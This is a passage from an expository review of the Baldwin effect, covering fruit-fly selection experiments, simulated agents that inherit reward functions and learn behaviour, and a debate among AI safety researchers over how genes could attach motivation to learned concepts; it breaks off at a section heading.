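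Finally, selection needs heritable differences, and animals seem to have plenty of these in their ability to learn. Versace cites a study of honeybees in which genes accounted for 39 to 54 per cent of the variation in a feeding reflex. In another study, researchers built a fly population with a mutation that disrupted learning about smells, in which only 23 other places in the genome varied. Within a few generations, eight of those places acting together had restored the flies' ability to learn about smells, and no single combination of genes had prevailed.

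However, a population that varies in its ability to learn may not vary in the particular instinct that would replace learning. A mutation that supplied a useful instinct could also have serious side effects, just as one mutation that impairs learning in flies makes the females sterile.

### How learning can hide genetic differences

Selection acts on what animals do, so it cannot favour a good genotype if learning makes all the animals behave alike. Theorists call this the hiding effect. If one squirrel inherits the first half of the nut-cracking sequence and another inherits none, but both master it in a morning, they will be equally well fed from then on. The gene for the first half will then spread very slowly or not at all.

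Learning can also have the opposite effect. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, explain the two outcomes by which flies benefit most from learning. For example, suppose one fly innately lays 40 per cent of her eggs on the safe fruit and another lays 60 per cent. If they lay equal numbers of eggs and only those on the safe fruit survive, the second fly leaves 1.5 times as many offspring. If learning raises the two flies to 70 and 75 per cent, the ratio falls to 1.07, and selection on the genes almost stops. But if flies with a stronger innate preference for the safe fruit also learn better to choose it, learning might raise the two flies to 45 and 80 per cent. The ratio would then be about 1.8, and selection would be stronger than without learning.

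In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, learning strengthens selection while many genes are undecided and weakens it once only a few undecided genes remain. Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2020), in *What the Baldwin Effect affects depends on the nature of plasticity*, find a similar pattern in earlier theory, where plasticity helps a useful trait appear sooner but slows its final fixation in the genes.

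Learning takes time and energy, which weakens the hiding effect. Two squirrels may end up equally skilled, but if one spent an extra week learning, it went hungry that week, and selection can act on the difference. Selection should therefore be least likely to make a trait innate when learning it is quick, easy and reliable, because hiding is then strongest.

### Which parts of a skill genes take over

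Most skills have parts, and not all of them need to become innate. Morgan and colleagues used a simulation to find out which parts selection makes innate first. Each of their 1,000 organisms can acquire ten traits, each with its own gene. An organism with the "fixed" allele is certain to acquire the trait, while one with the "plastic" allele acquires it with some probability *p*, usually one half. No allele makes the trait impossible, so the model covers only the later stage of the Baldwin effect, when the animals can already learn the skill. About a tenth of the alleles are fixed at the start. Mutation mostly produces plastic alleles, which prevents the fixed ones from taking over completely.

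Learning in this model takes no time or energy, but it sometimes fails, and failure is enough to favour the fixed allele. If a trait adds *f* to an organism's fitness and is learned with probability *p*, the plastic allele adds *pf* on average and the fixed allele adds *f*, a difference of (1 − *p*)*f*. The fixed allele's advantage is therefore larger when the trait matters more and when it is harder to learn. In the simulations, too, fixed alleles were most common after 500 generations for the traits that contributed most to fitness and for those that organisms were least likely to learn.

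Morgan and colleagues also let the traits depend on each other. In one version, the traits form a chain, as they do in some methods of making stone tools, where the maker must shape the core precisely before the final blow detaches the tool. The benefit of each trait then depends on what share of the chain up to that point the organism has acquired:

F = F₀ + Σ *f*ₜ*m*ₜᵈ

Here F₀ is a baseline fitness, *f*ₜ is the greatest possible benefit from trait *t*, *m*ₜ is the share of traits 1 to *t* that the organism has, and *d* controls how much a missing trait matters. With ten traits of equal value and *d* = 1, the first trait adds about 29 times as much to fitness as the last, because it contributes to every term in the sum and the last trait contributes only to one. The simulated populations therefore fixed the early traits more often than the late ones. They fixed fewer traits when *d* was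 low, since a few traits then gave most of the benefit.

A simulated organism learns with whatever probability the programmer chooses, so the researchers repeated part of the test with people. They recruited 2,400 participants online, in 40 "generations" of 60. Each participant saw pictures of eight amoebas labelled good or bad, and after 15 seconds had to sort them from memory. The amoebas differed in colour, nucleus colour, and whether they had spots. The rule for which were good used a single feature, a combination of two, or a single feature with an exception. Each person did the task under all three kinds of rule, in 18 separate lines of descent, three of which were only for practice.

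Every participant also had eight imaginary genes, one for each amoeba. A fixed allele counted as a correct answer whatever the person said. Fitness was (*N*/4 − 1)³, where *N* was the number of amoebas either correctly sorted or covered by a fixed allele, with a very small minimum value. Someone with seven out of eight therefore had 42 per cent of the fitness of someone with all eight. The program chose parents in proportion to fitness and passed their imaginary genes on to the next batch of participants.

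| Task | Correct answers without help from genes | Fixed alleles in the last generation |
|---|---|---|
| One feature decides | 99% | 28% |
| Two features in combination | 89% | 42% |
| One feature with an exception | 85% | 60% |
| – ordinary amoebas | 88% | 55% |
| – exceptional amoebas | 73% | 76% |

Mutation alone would have kept fixed alleles at about 25 per cent, so selection had almost no effect where people rarely made mistakes. It had the largest effect on the exceptional amoebas, which people found hardest. The experiment shows that the pattern of human errors can direct selection towards the difficult parts of a task, but it cannot show that real genes could supply those parts, because the program gave every amoeba a gene that solved it perfectly, which built in Mayley's correlation from the start.

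The simulations also left out environmental change, which Morgan and colleagues accept as an important limitation. They cite modelling by other researchers in which plasticity declines so slowly that the environment is likely to change again before much plasticity is lost. In further simulations, effective learning from others reduced the spread of fixed alleles.

If their account is right, a skill shaped by the Baldwin effect should still involve learning, but only of the easy or unimportant parts. Morgan and colleagues see this in archer fish, which shoot down insects with jets of water. The young fish improve markedly after watching an adult once. Young zebra finches can develop the normal song of their species after hearing only recordings of their own malformed attempts. Both cases fit the prediction, but neither shows whether these animals' ancestors once had to learn much more.

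### Waddington's flies

The best-known experiment on genetic assimilation involved no learning. In the early 1950s, Waddington exposed fruit-fly pupae to 40°C for four hours, and some grew into adults with a small vein missing from their wings. He bred from these flies and heated their offspring in the same way. After about fourteen generations, a few flies lacked the vein even without the heat. He bred from these and produced lines in which the vein was often missing at ordinary temperatures.

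The usual explanation is that many genes slightly affect whether the vein forms. At normal temperatures the genetic differences between flies do not show, because the vein forms in spite of them. Heat pushes the most susceptible flies past the threshold at which the vein fails to form, which lets the experimenter select them. After enough generations, their descendants have so many of the relevant variants that they cross the threshold without heat. Heat exposed genetic differences to selection, whereas easy learning hides them. The experiment demonstrated the last step of the Baldwin effect with a trait that no fly had learned. The trait had no obvious use for the flies and spread because Waddington chose the parents.

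### Oranges and pineapples

Mery and Kawecki came closer to a direct test by studying egg-laying in fruit flies. Each generation, they put 150 flies from each line into a cage with two dishes of food, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple juice. The flies could lay eggs on either dish during three three-hour periods, with fresh dishes each time. At the start of the experiment, the flies slightly preferred orange, laying 58 per cent of their eggs on it.

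In the "Innate Orange" lines, the researchers raised the next generation only from eggs laid on orange, nearly always during the third period. They did the same in the "Learning Orange" lines, but also added bitter quinine to the pineapple dish during the first period, so the flies could learn to avoid pineapple before laying the eggs used for the next generation. In the "Innate Pineapple" and "Learning Pineapple" lines, they swapped the two fruits. In the control lines, they alternated between the fruits each generation. They began with eight lines of each kind and continued for 47 generations, with a few interruptions. After 23 and 46 generations, they tested which fruit the flies preferred without quinine and took this as the measure of innate preference.

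Learning had opposite effects on the evolution of innate preferences for the two fruits. The Learning Orange lines evolved a weaker innate preference for orange than the Innate Orange lines, as expected from the hiding effect, and the difference was statistically significant in both tests. The Learning Pineapple lines evolved a stronger innate preference for pineapple than the Innate Pineapple lines, as Baldwin would have expected. After 46 generations, the Innate Pineapple lines laid 41 to 43 per cent of their eggs on pineapple, almost the same as at the start, while the Learning Pineapple lines laid 45 to 52 per cent.

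The pineapple result was less secure by then. An insecticide accident at generation 27 had killed 14 of the 39 remaining lines, leaving only four lines of each pineapple type. The difference was significant at generation 23 but not at generation 46, unless the researchers combined the eggs from the second and third periods. Still, every surviving Learning Pineapple line laid a larger share of its eggs on pineapple than any Innate Pineapple line did.

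Mery and Kawecki could not say why the results differed between the fruits. They suggest that learning narrowed the differences between genotypes in the orange lines and widened them in the pineapple lines. Consistent with this, the Learning Pineapple lines with the strongest innate preference for pineapple also tended to be the best learners, though with only eight lines, and later four, the correlation narrowly missed significance. Another possible explanation is that flies tend to lay eggs where other females have laid. A fly with a rare gene for preferring pineapple might therefore lay on orange with the others and gain little from the gene. If learning shifted the other flies towards pineapple, the gene could take effect.

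All these explanations are hard to reconcile with one finding. Every generation of the Learning Pineapple lines had the chance to learn to avoid orange, yet when Mery and Kawecki tested the flies, training against orange had no detectable effect in the third period, when flies laid the eggs that founded the next generation. Training against pineapple did have an effect. They suggest that a small minority of flies may have learned to avoid orange, or that the whole population may have done so earlier in the experiment, but they have no data to confirm either.

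The pineapple lines are probably the best experimental evidence that an opportunity to learn can speed up the evolution of an innate preference, but they do not quite show a learned behaviour becoming innate. The original population had no detectable ability to learn from this training, so the flies had no learned habit that could become innate. Their ability to learn and their innate preference evolved together, and neither had replaced the other by the end. A stricter test would start with flies that already learned to avoid orange when trained, keep pineapple as the right choice in every generation, and check whether untrained descendants came to avoid orange as strongly as their trained ancestors had.

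The experiment contradicted the common view that learning evolves only in changing environments. Both sets of learning lines became better learners, although the right choice never changed. An earlier model had predicted this for populations whose innate preference is still far from the best one, because learning can make up part of the difference. The model also implies that the advantage of learning will disappear if the innate preference reaches the best one, which never happened in these flies.

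### Inheriting a readiness to learn

Other selection experiments changed how animals learn, but what they learned still depended on experience. *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies* (Mery and Kawecki, 2002) reports the 51-generation experiment, described earlier, in which flies came to learn faster about any flavour paired with quinine. According to Versace, the flies' learning had improved significantly within about 15 generations.

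Animals also learn some things more readily than others, which psychologists call prepared learning. Monkeys, for example, readily learn to fear snakes but not flowers. Researchers can easily suggest after the fact that selection caused such a bias, and Dunlap described the earlier explanations as "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking" in an article from her university (UMSL, 2014). She and her colleague David Stephens set out to produce such a bias themselves.

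*Experimental evolution of prepared learning* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2014) describes the experiment discussed earlier, in which flies came to learn best about whichever cue, colour or smell, had reliably accompanied quinine for 40 generations. Dunlap had already reported the main result in her thesis.

A rat experiment published in 1940 suggests that selection can unintentionally change which cues animals rely on. The psychologist Robert Tryon bred one line from rats that made few errors in a maze and another from rats that made many, selecting only on the number of errors. Versace reports that the good performers typically relied on spatial cues such as left and right, while the poor performers relied on visual cues such as light and dark.

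None of these animals inherited a behaviour that its ancestors had learned. The flies in the colour lines inherited something closer to a bias toward learning from one kind of cue, and selection left open what they learned from it. Later researchers cannot easily continue the work with the same flies, because the group lost its evolved populations during the pandemic shutdown, according to Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*, a page from Dunlap's laboratory.

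The quinine experiments also share a limitation with Hinton and Nowlan's model, in that both started with the standard of success already in place. In Mery and Kawecki's orange and pineapple experiment, first-generation flies laid less than 2 per cent of their eggs on food containing quinine, although they showed no sign of learning from it. Because the flies already disliked quinine, selection did not have to produce that dislike. It changed where they laid their eggs once the quinine was gone, and how well they learned from having tasted it.

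## Simulated agents that inherit goals and learn behaviour

Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have studied how goals evolve by building simulated agents that inherit a goal and learn the behaviour that serves it. These simulations show which goals selection favours and what happens to a goal once genes also encode the behaviour.

### Separating the goal from the behaviour

Such an agent has two parts. One is an evaluation function, or reward function, which assigns a number to the agent's situation or to what has just happened. The agent's genes fix this function for life. The other part chooses actions and learns by trial and error to choose those that lead to higher numbers. Computer scientists call this reinforcement learning.

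Fitness is separate from both the inherited goal and the learned behaviour. It might depend on how much an agent eats or how many offspring it leaves, but the agent never receives it as a signal. If an agent's genes assign a high value to standing beside a predator, the agent will learn to stand beside predators, and it will die sooner if it learns well. Selection therefore acts on the goal through the behaviour the agent learns from it.

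The roboticists Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano explain in *Learning and evolution* (1999) why this arrangement could be useful. Selection acts on a single measure of an animal's whole life, its number of offspring. The animal's senses supply information at every moment, but only very indirect information about how well it is doing or what it should change. Evolution may be able to turn some of this information into a reward signal that the animal generates itself. For example, sweetness can reward a squirrel within seconds of a bite, long before the meal affects how many young it raises.

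### Ackley and Littman's artificial world

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, the classic example of this design, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether agents could learn if natural selection were the only feedback. Programmers normally decide what a learning program should find rewarding, but these agents had to inherit their rewards.

The agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, predators to avoid, trees for shelter, and walls. They gained energy by eating and bred once they had enough. No program scored them or picked the parents, so a line of agents continued only if its members survived and reproduced.

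Each agent had two small neural networks. The evaluation network took in what the agent sensed and produced a single number, and its connection strengths came from the genes and never changed during life. The action network took in the same information and produced a move. It began life with inherited connection strengths, but learning then altered them. After each move, the agent compared its new evaluation with the previous one:

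reward = evaluation now − evaluation one step earlier

Learning made the same move more likely in that situation if the number had risen and less likely if it had fallen. Offspring inherited the genes their parents were born with, changed only by mutation and recombination, and none of what their parents had learned.

These agents could inherit plant-eating in two ways. A gene in the evaluation network could make nearby plants count as good, so that the agent learned to approach them. A gene in the action network could instead make the agent approach plants from birth. The goal may be easier to encode than the behaviour, because one positive connection from the sight of a plant could be enough for the goal, whereas the behaviour needs a suitable connection for each direction a plant might be in.

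Ackley and Littman simulated populations that both evolved and learned, only evolved, only learned, or did neither. Populations that did both were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than those that only evolved or only learned.

They then let one successful population run far beyond the original time limit and examined which of its genes selection was preserving. Mutations in a gene that matters tend to disappear because the agents that carry them do badly, so the gene changes more slowly over the generations than one with no function, which changes as fast as mutation allows. Early in the run, selection strongly preserved the goal genes that made plants count as good. Later it preserved the genes for approaching plants more strongly, and those goal genes became freer to change.

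This is a Baldwin effect, since agents first learned to approach plants and their descendants did so from birth. The inherited goal arose by mutation, not by learning, and spread because it led agents to learn something useful. Once genes supplied the behaviour directly, the goal mattered less, and the selection that had maintained it weakened.

The population eventually died out. Ackley and Littman linked its long success to the Baldwin effect and its extinction to what they called shielding, in which good inborn behaviour protects a bad inherited goal from selection. For example, suppose squirrels run from hawks by instinct, and a mutation makes being near a hawk feel pleasant. A squirrel that always runs at once seldom has the chance to learn from this pleasure, so the mutation does little harm and can spread by drift. But the squirrel keeps learning throughout its life, and whenever a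 hawk comes close, the pleasure slightly weakens its tendency to run. If it lives long enough or meets hawks often enough, the bad goal may overcome the instinct.

Shielding is the reverse of the hiding effect, in which easy learning protects poor instincts from selection. If shielding is common, inherited goals should be most reliable where animals still have to learn the behaviour, because a bad goal then does immediate damage. The long run followed only one population, so it shows that shielding can happen but not how often.

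### Which reward leads to the highest fitness?

Ackley and Littman let goals evolve and then examined the results. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues looked for the inherited reward that would give a particular kind of learner the highest fitness in a particular kind of world. In their simulations, a reward for fitness itself was often a poor choice, even though it is the obvious one.

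Reward is what the agent finds good from birth, while value is its learned prediction of how much reward will follow from a situation. A squirrel might inherit a liking for the taste of nuts and learn to value the sight of the tree that bears them. The search covers only the inherited reward, and each agent still has to learn its own values and actions.

The best reward function, *r*\*, is the one that maximises average fitness:

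*r*\* = arg max over *r* of E[*F*(*h*)]

The researchers give an agent a candidate reward function, *r*, and let it live and learn in a randomly chosen world. Everything that happens to the agent during that lifetime is *h*, and its fitness, counted at the end, is *F*(*h*). They repeat this over many worlds and lifetimes, take the average, E, and move on to the next candidate.

One candidate is the fitness-based reward, which rewards exactly the events that count towards fitness. If fitness were the number of offspring, for example, it would give one point at each birth and nothing otherwise. Because this reward is included, the best candidate can never do worse than it. Whether another candidate does better depends on the learner and the world.

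### The bird that stopped finding worms

One of their worlds is a grid of nine squares, arranged as three corridors closed at the right-hand end. A simulated bird can move between the corridors only at the left. One worm is always at the closed end of one corridor, and the bird can detect it only when standing on the same square. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the closed end of one of the other two corridors. The bird lives for 10,000 steps, and its fitness is the number of worms it eats.

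The bird learns by counting how often each outcome follows each action in each situation. At every step, it uses these counts to plan the actions that should bring the most reward. Its weakness is that it defines its situation only by what it senses now, ignoring which corridors it has visited since its last meal.

Suppose the bird inherits only a reward for eating. At first it has no reason to prefer any action, so it wanders at random until it finds and eats a worm. From its records, it then predicts food at the end of that corridor, the one place where the next worm cannot be. Each failed visit lowers the predicted chance of a worm there but never makes it zero, while the bird predicts no food at all in the other corridors. It therefore keeps returning to the empty corridor, usually for the rest of its life.

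Singh and colleagues also let the reward depend on how long ago the bird last took the same action in the same situation. This part of the reward is 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since then, so it is zero after one step, 0.5 after two, and 0.95 after twenty. They then searched for the best balance between rewarding meals and rewarding actions the bird had not taken recently.

| Inherited reward | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Average number of worms eaten |
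|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only (fitness-based) | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating ate about one worm in its life, far fewer than a bird given no reward. The best reward put nearly seven times as much weight on doing something different as on eating. With this reward, the bird's records were still wrong about where to find food, but after it had visited one corridor, the actions needed to enter the others were more rewarding, so it searched them in turn. Without some reward for eating, it would have walked over worms and left most of them uneaten.

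A bird that remembered where it had looked could do much better. Taking the shortest route from one worm to the next, with an occasional wrong guess, it would need between eight and nine steps per worm on average, which allows about 1,150 worms in a lifetime. The best reward produced only about a third of that. This reward partly made up for the bird's missing memory, so it was not necessarily the best goal for other animals in that world.

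Programmers sometimes speed up learning with "shaping rewards", extra rewards that leave the best course of action unchanged and whose influence fades as the agent learns. These would not have helped the bird, because the problem was the plan that looked best according to its records, and it needed a reason to keep exploring for as long as it lived.

### Playing with boxes before there is food

In the other experiment, the agents had too little time rather than too little memory. Each agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two of the four corners. The boxes' positions varied between agents but stayed fixed during each agent's life. A closed box contained food, but once the agent opened it, the food escaped unless the agent ate it on the next step. An open box had a one in ten chance of closing again at each step.

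In one version, agents lived for 20,000 steps and there was no food for the first 10,000. An agent that inherited only the fitness-based reward got the same small penalty in every situation during that first half, so it had no reason to learn anything about boxes. The best of roughly 54,000 reward functions also gave a large reward for having just eaten, but it reduced the penalty for being hungry from 0.05 to 0.01 when a box was half open. This small difference was enough to make agents open empty boxes repeatedly, so when food appeared, they already knew where the boxes were and how to reach them.

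The same reward also led them to feed more effectively by running back and forth between the boxes, because the trip usually took less time than waiting for one box to close. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box and waited. The best reward again did better than the fitness-based one when food was available from the start, though its advantage was more striking when food came late.

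Opening a box is a proxy for fitness, which means it correlates with fitness but is easier to detect or pursue. Some other reward functions made agents keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents didn't stop to eat. A proxy that raises fitness when an agent values it a little can lower fitness when the agent values it too much.

Animals seem to inherit such goals. In 1950, the psychologist Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without reward. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar place rather than eat, and will cross an electrified grid to do so. Singh and colleagues doubt an older theory that animals learn to enjoy exploring because it has led to food or comfort. They argue that children explore too soon after birth to have learned this connection, and that exploration remains rewarding without further pairing with food,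 whereas learned rewards fade. They conclude that curiosity and hunger differ only in how directly they lead to reproduction.

In both worlds the search found a goal, since each agent learned or planned its own behaviour. The inherited goal reflected what all the agents had in common, such as the need to open boxes, and each agent learned what differed between lives, such as where the boxes were. The advantage of a proxy depends on the learner's limits, because an agent that could sense everything relevant and live long enough to perfect its behaviour would eventually behave just as well with a fitness-based reward. Animals have short lives and partial information, and these limits may also help to explain human motives.

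However, these experiments had no genes, mutations or generations. A program tried a large set of rewards and kept the best, so the result shows which rewards selection would favour but doesn't show that evolution could find them. The researchers also chose which features a reward could depend on, expecting a preference for neglected actions to help, and set the speed at which boxes closed so that running between them would be worthwhile. The experiments did not show a Baldwin effect either, because no agent learned a goal that its descendants then inherited.

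### Networks that inherit only a head start

Midler and Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, bred neural networks for how well they performed after training. Each network's "genes" were its initial connection strengths. In every generation, the networks trained briefly, and the program selected the three best performers as parents. As in other Baldwinian algorithms, the offspring inherited the strengths their parents had before training, with small random changes.

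In the main task, a network had to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly and sing. In every generation, each network trained for 100 epochs (passes through the examples). The researchers then measured how many epochs a network needed to reach more than 99 per cent accuracy. Networks with no evolutionary history needed 1,597 epochs on average, while those from the 4,000th generation needed 148.

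Before training, however, the evolved networks' errors on the task stayed level or increased over the 4,000 generations. On a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, networks bred in a similar way for 2,000 generations kept the pole up for an average of 5.3 time steps, no better than the 6.9 steps of untrained networks. Networks produced by ordinary training, or by evolution without learning, reached the maximum of 1,000. Still, when tested on random positions of the pole and cart, the evolved networks' choices of left or right matched those of the successful networks more often than chance would predict.

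The evolved networks had inherited a readiness to learn rather than the finished behaviour. This makes sense because the program scored each network only after training and did not penalise mistakes made along the way, so a network gained nothing directly from performing well at the start. Mayley's argument that genes replace learning only when learning has some disadvantage seems to apply here too. The networks did not inherit a goal either, because they all learned from correct answers that the researchers supplied.

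eLife published the study, Midler and Vazquez (2026), with reviews, and judged the work useful but the evidence incomplete. One reviewer asked how much selection had contributed and wanted a comparison with networks that simply trained a little, received random changes, and trained again. Another thought the results must depend heavily on the amount of training in each generation. The evolved networks were still failing after their allotted 100 epochs but succeeded with 48 more.

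The second reviewer also questioned how new the method was and named similar methods from 2017, 2018 and 2020. Midler and Vazquez had presented their study as filling a gap left by models that pass learned connections to offspring, and they counted Hinton and Nowlan's model among these. But as the reviewer pointed out, Hinton and Nowlan's organisms passed on their undecided genes unchanged. The large drop in training time therefore supports the claim that selection can produce fast learners more than the claim that the study was the first to show this.

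### Chess players with inherited preferences

Combining evolution with learning doesn't guarantee a Baldwin effect. In *Neuroevolution Arena*, Ge and Cheng (2026) simulated a grid of up to 10,000 competing cells, each with its own neural network. In one version, the first layer of the network evolved while later layers learned. Versions with reinforcement learning reached higher fitness during training, but which version won in later contests depended on the network's design and the training run. Ge and Cheng do not claim a Baldwin effect, which they say would need separate causal tests.

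Resendez Prado (2026), in *Personality Requires Struggle*, takes a similar position on a simulation of chess players. Each player combined a fixed program, trained on 400,000 human games to suggest moves, with eight small evolved networks that adjusted its suggestions. In the version with learning, the networks' connections also changed slightly during a game, but offspring did not inherit these changes. Each population had 20 players and evolved for 50 generations. Fitness depended mostly on how often a player agreed with the suggested moves, and partly on how many games it won.

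Resendez Prado describes three regimes. In the main comparison, the opponent was a different chess program that imitates weak human players. Populations that learned kept improving slowly and developed different styles of play, which he calls exploration. Populations without learning more often found one good set of genes early and then stopped improving, which he calls a lottery. Eight of the ten populations without learning ended with a win rate of exactly 50 per cent, compared with one of the ten that learned.

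The third regime appeared when the opponent and the move-suggesting program were the same model. In most of these tests, players were accepting every suggestion within 13 generations, so their evolved networks no longer had any effect. In the remaining test, the suggestions came from a stronger version of the model, and the evolved networks had no effect from the first generation onward.

Learning did not make the populations fitter. After 50 generations, average fitness was 0.471 with learning and 0.485 without it, a difference well within chance. The populations that learned varied more in how often they agreed with the suggested moves, ranging from 32 to 54 per cent, compared with 34 to 48 per cent for those that did not learn. But with only ten populations of each kind, one interval estimate for the ratio of the two variances ran from 0.78 to 6.35, which is consistent with equal variances.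 The ratio rose steadily over the later generations, and Resendez Prado treats this trend as his main result. Because each generation descends from the last, the points on that trend are not independent, so his very small p-value probably overstates the evidence.

He also switched learning off in two evolved players. Against the weakest opponent, one of them won 41 per cent of its games with learning and 25 per cent without it, so part of its skill came from learning. The other did better without learning against all three opponents, although its ancestors had evolved with learning switched on. Against the opponent of middle strength, it won 25 per cent of its games without learning and 4 per cent with it.

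Resendez Prado sees partial genetic assimilation in the first player, because even without learning it had an agreement score of 44 per cent, compared with 22.5 per cent for the move-suggesting program alone. These figures seem to measure different things. He defines agreement as choosing the program's first suggestion, so the program alone would score 100 per cent, while the 22.5 per cent is how often the program's suggestions match the opponent's moves. A better test would compare players from early and late generations with learning switched off, to see whether the later ones start out better. Resendez Prado accepts that a full demonstration would require tracking assimilation over hundreds of generations.

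These players mostly inherited behaviour, such as a tendency to move knights or accept risky suggestions, along with some readiness to adjust during a game. They also inherited something closer to a goal, a standard for ranking outcomes. Before moving, a player simulated the position after each of its three best candidate moves, scored each position with one of its evolved networks, and chose the move with the highest score. When Resendez Prado removed this step in three populations, the average win rate fell from 42 to 11 per cent. Learning could change the standard a little during a game, but he had written the rewards that guided learning himself, and they could not evolve.

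## How genes could attach motivation to something that must be learned

The simulated agents could inherit goals easily because their programmers had given them an input for everything worth wanting. Ackley and Littman's agents sensed plants directly, so a gene could make them value plants by setting a single connection. Animals have similar inputs for sweetness, warmth and pain. But people also care about friendship, reputation and death, which no sense detects directly. A child has to form concepts of them from experience before it can want or fear them.

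### The inaccessibility argument

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that genes cannot attach motivation directly to concepts that must be learned. He started from an engineering problem. Before training, a programmer who wants an AI to value trees cannot write a rule that counts the trees in the AI's model of the world, because nobody knows which parts of the network will represent trees. Turner thinks the same difficulty applies to genes and the brain.

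Turner starts from the premise that people learn a concept such as "death" during their lives. The cells that represent it probably differ from one person to the next, so the concept has no fixed location in the brain. To make people fear death directly, genes would have to build a circuit that became active only when a person thought about death. That circuit would need input from the cells that represent death, and genes cannot specify a connection to cells whose location varies unpredictably. Turner infers that no such circuit exists, either for death or for most other things people think about, such as their families, their status or being cheated.

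The argument doesn't apply to sensory signals. The cells that carry signals out of the eye are in a predictable place, so genes could build a circuit that takes input from them, responds to something like a baby's face, and releases reward. Turner therefore accepts that genes influence what people value. He thinks they do it through fairly simple machinery, including the layout of the brain, its learning rules, and rewards tied to the senses.

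Turner argues that an inherited circuit that finds the concept of a person by its location in the brain either does not exist or is not an important cause of caring about others. Such a circuit might seem workable because edge detectors form in much the same region in most people and shape detectors usually form in another, so the concept of a person might form at a reliable distance from both. Turner replies that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas, so their concept of a person probably forms somewhere else. A circuit that checked the usual place would miss it, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone does.

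One critic objected that a change in the physical layout of the brain might not affect how a circuit finds the concept, since neuroscientists know little about how layout relates to what the brain computes. People may also come to care about others by several routes, some of which do not depend on sight. The example of blind people is strong evidence against a single circuit at a fixed location, but weaker evidence against inherited access to the concept in general.

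Turner first put the chance that genes reach several such concepts at about 4 per cent. He raised it to 8 per cent after talking to another researcher, Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3 per cent, partly because of Lehrman's argument about the pecking of newly hatched chicks. That argument seems a poor reason to lower the estimate. Lehrman showed that an apparently inborn behaviour has a history in the embryo, but genes can rely on a history that every embryo shares.

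### A crude detector that trains a better one

The writer Jacob Cannell replied that evolution must have solved this problem many times, because otherwise learning would have been of little use to animals. He calls the solution proxy matching. Genes build a simple detector for something that usually accompanies the target. Learning then finds the representation whose activity best matches the detector's, so the genes don't have to specify where the brain will represent the target.

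Cannell's main example is imprinting, in which a young animal forms a lasting attachment early in life. In his account, a newly hatched chick has an inborn detector for something like a large moving object that stays nearby, which in normal conditions is nearly always a parent. While the chick follows the parent, its brain learns what that parent looks like, and this learned representation gradually takes over from the detector. Afterwards the chick follows only its parent, or a very good imitation.

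A crude detector can train a more accurate one because the learner already distinguishes the objects around it. Suppose the inborn detector responds on 80 per cent of the occasions when the hen is in view and on 5 per cent of other occasions. The chick is also forming representations of its siblings, the water dish and the hen. Its representation of the hen will match the detector's signal most closely, so a learning rule that strengthens good predictors will connect that representation to following. The chick can then recognise the hen when she sits still, even if the inborn detector misses her.

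This method fails when the early environment is abnormal. A chick that meets a human or a glider at the wrong moment may become attached to it instead. Cannell sees the same pattern in the Westermarck effect, the lack of sexual attraction between people who grew up together. If an inborn circuit treats the most familiar people of childhood as kin, it will fail to recognise siblings raised apart. Cannell regards these errors as signs of proxy matching. They show that the process begins with a rough cue, but Turner would expect them too, since he also thinks values grow out of simple sensory signals.

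Cannell extends the idea to more abstract cases like jealousy by adding steps. Inborn cues first fix a person's attraction on somebody. Other inborn circuits respond to signs of interest, such as long looks, smiles, laughter and touching. When that somebody shows these signs towards someone else, the combination could pick out the concept "the person I want is attracted to another". Each step is plausible, but Cannell offers no experiment showing that jealousy develops this way.

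Turner replied that imprinting relies on things an animal senses directly, which his argument had already allowed for. The difficult cases are concepts such as being cheated, and he could not think of any proxy that would attach to this concept reliably enough to explain why people care so much about punishing cheats. Cannell conceded that proxy matching is reliable only when early life is reasonably normal. That may be enough for natural selection, since the method only has to work in most individuals, or in enough of them to produce many offspring.

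Another critic proposed that genes could pick out a concept by examples. Death, for instance, is what follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to act. A concept that fits all of these will be close enough to death for a fear of it to be useful, even if cultures disagree about ghosts. Turner replied that many of these clues are concepts that genes could not access either. His collaborator Quintin Pope objected that people's concepts, including their notions of death, vary too much for the method to work. Pope also thought a nearly universal fear of death could arise without genes referring to death at all, because anyone who values anything can work out that dying would put an end to it. He cited as evidence that adults often have to tell children that death is bad and is not just a long sleep.

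### Signals from inside the body

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit thinks the argument begins at the wrong point in evolutionary history. Organisms without brains find food, avoid danger and reproduce, using chemical and regulatory circuits that genes have shaped over a very long time. By the time larger brains evolved, these circuits already tracked much of what mattered for survival.

Kulveit thinks the newer parts of the brain connect to the older circuits mainly through interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. The brain learns to predict these internal signals as it does sights and sounds. Genes set a preferred value for some of these signals, such as "not hungry", and the animal learns which things in the world move the signals towards or away from that value. Food becomes important to the animal because it changes hunger, so the genes don't need to describe food.

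This avoids the problem of addresses because the older circuits are in predictable places, and the learned model becomes connected to them as it predicts what they do. In Kulveit's example, merely thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the body's fear chemistry, so the learned concept must be connected to the old circuit somehow.

Turner agreed that he should have discussed the older circuits, but asked for evidence that genes access abstract concepts through them. He also could not see how internal signals would make love for one's family easier to encode. His second point is stronger, because a bodily signal can become linked to a concept only if something triggers the signal. Low blood sugar can trigger hunger, but the first alarm at an armed stranger must come from pain, a loud noise, a threatening face or another person's fear. Kulveit's account therefore still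 depends on detectors like those Cannell describes. Its main contribution is to show that the brain's reward system had a rich set of internal signals to build on.

### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

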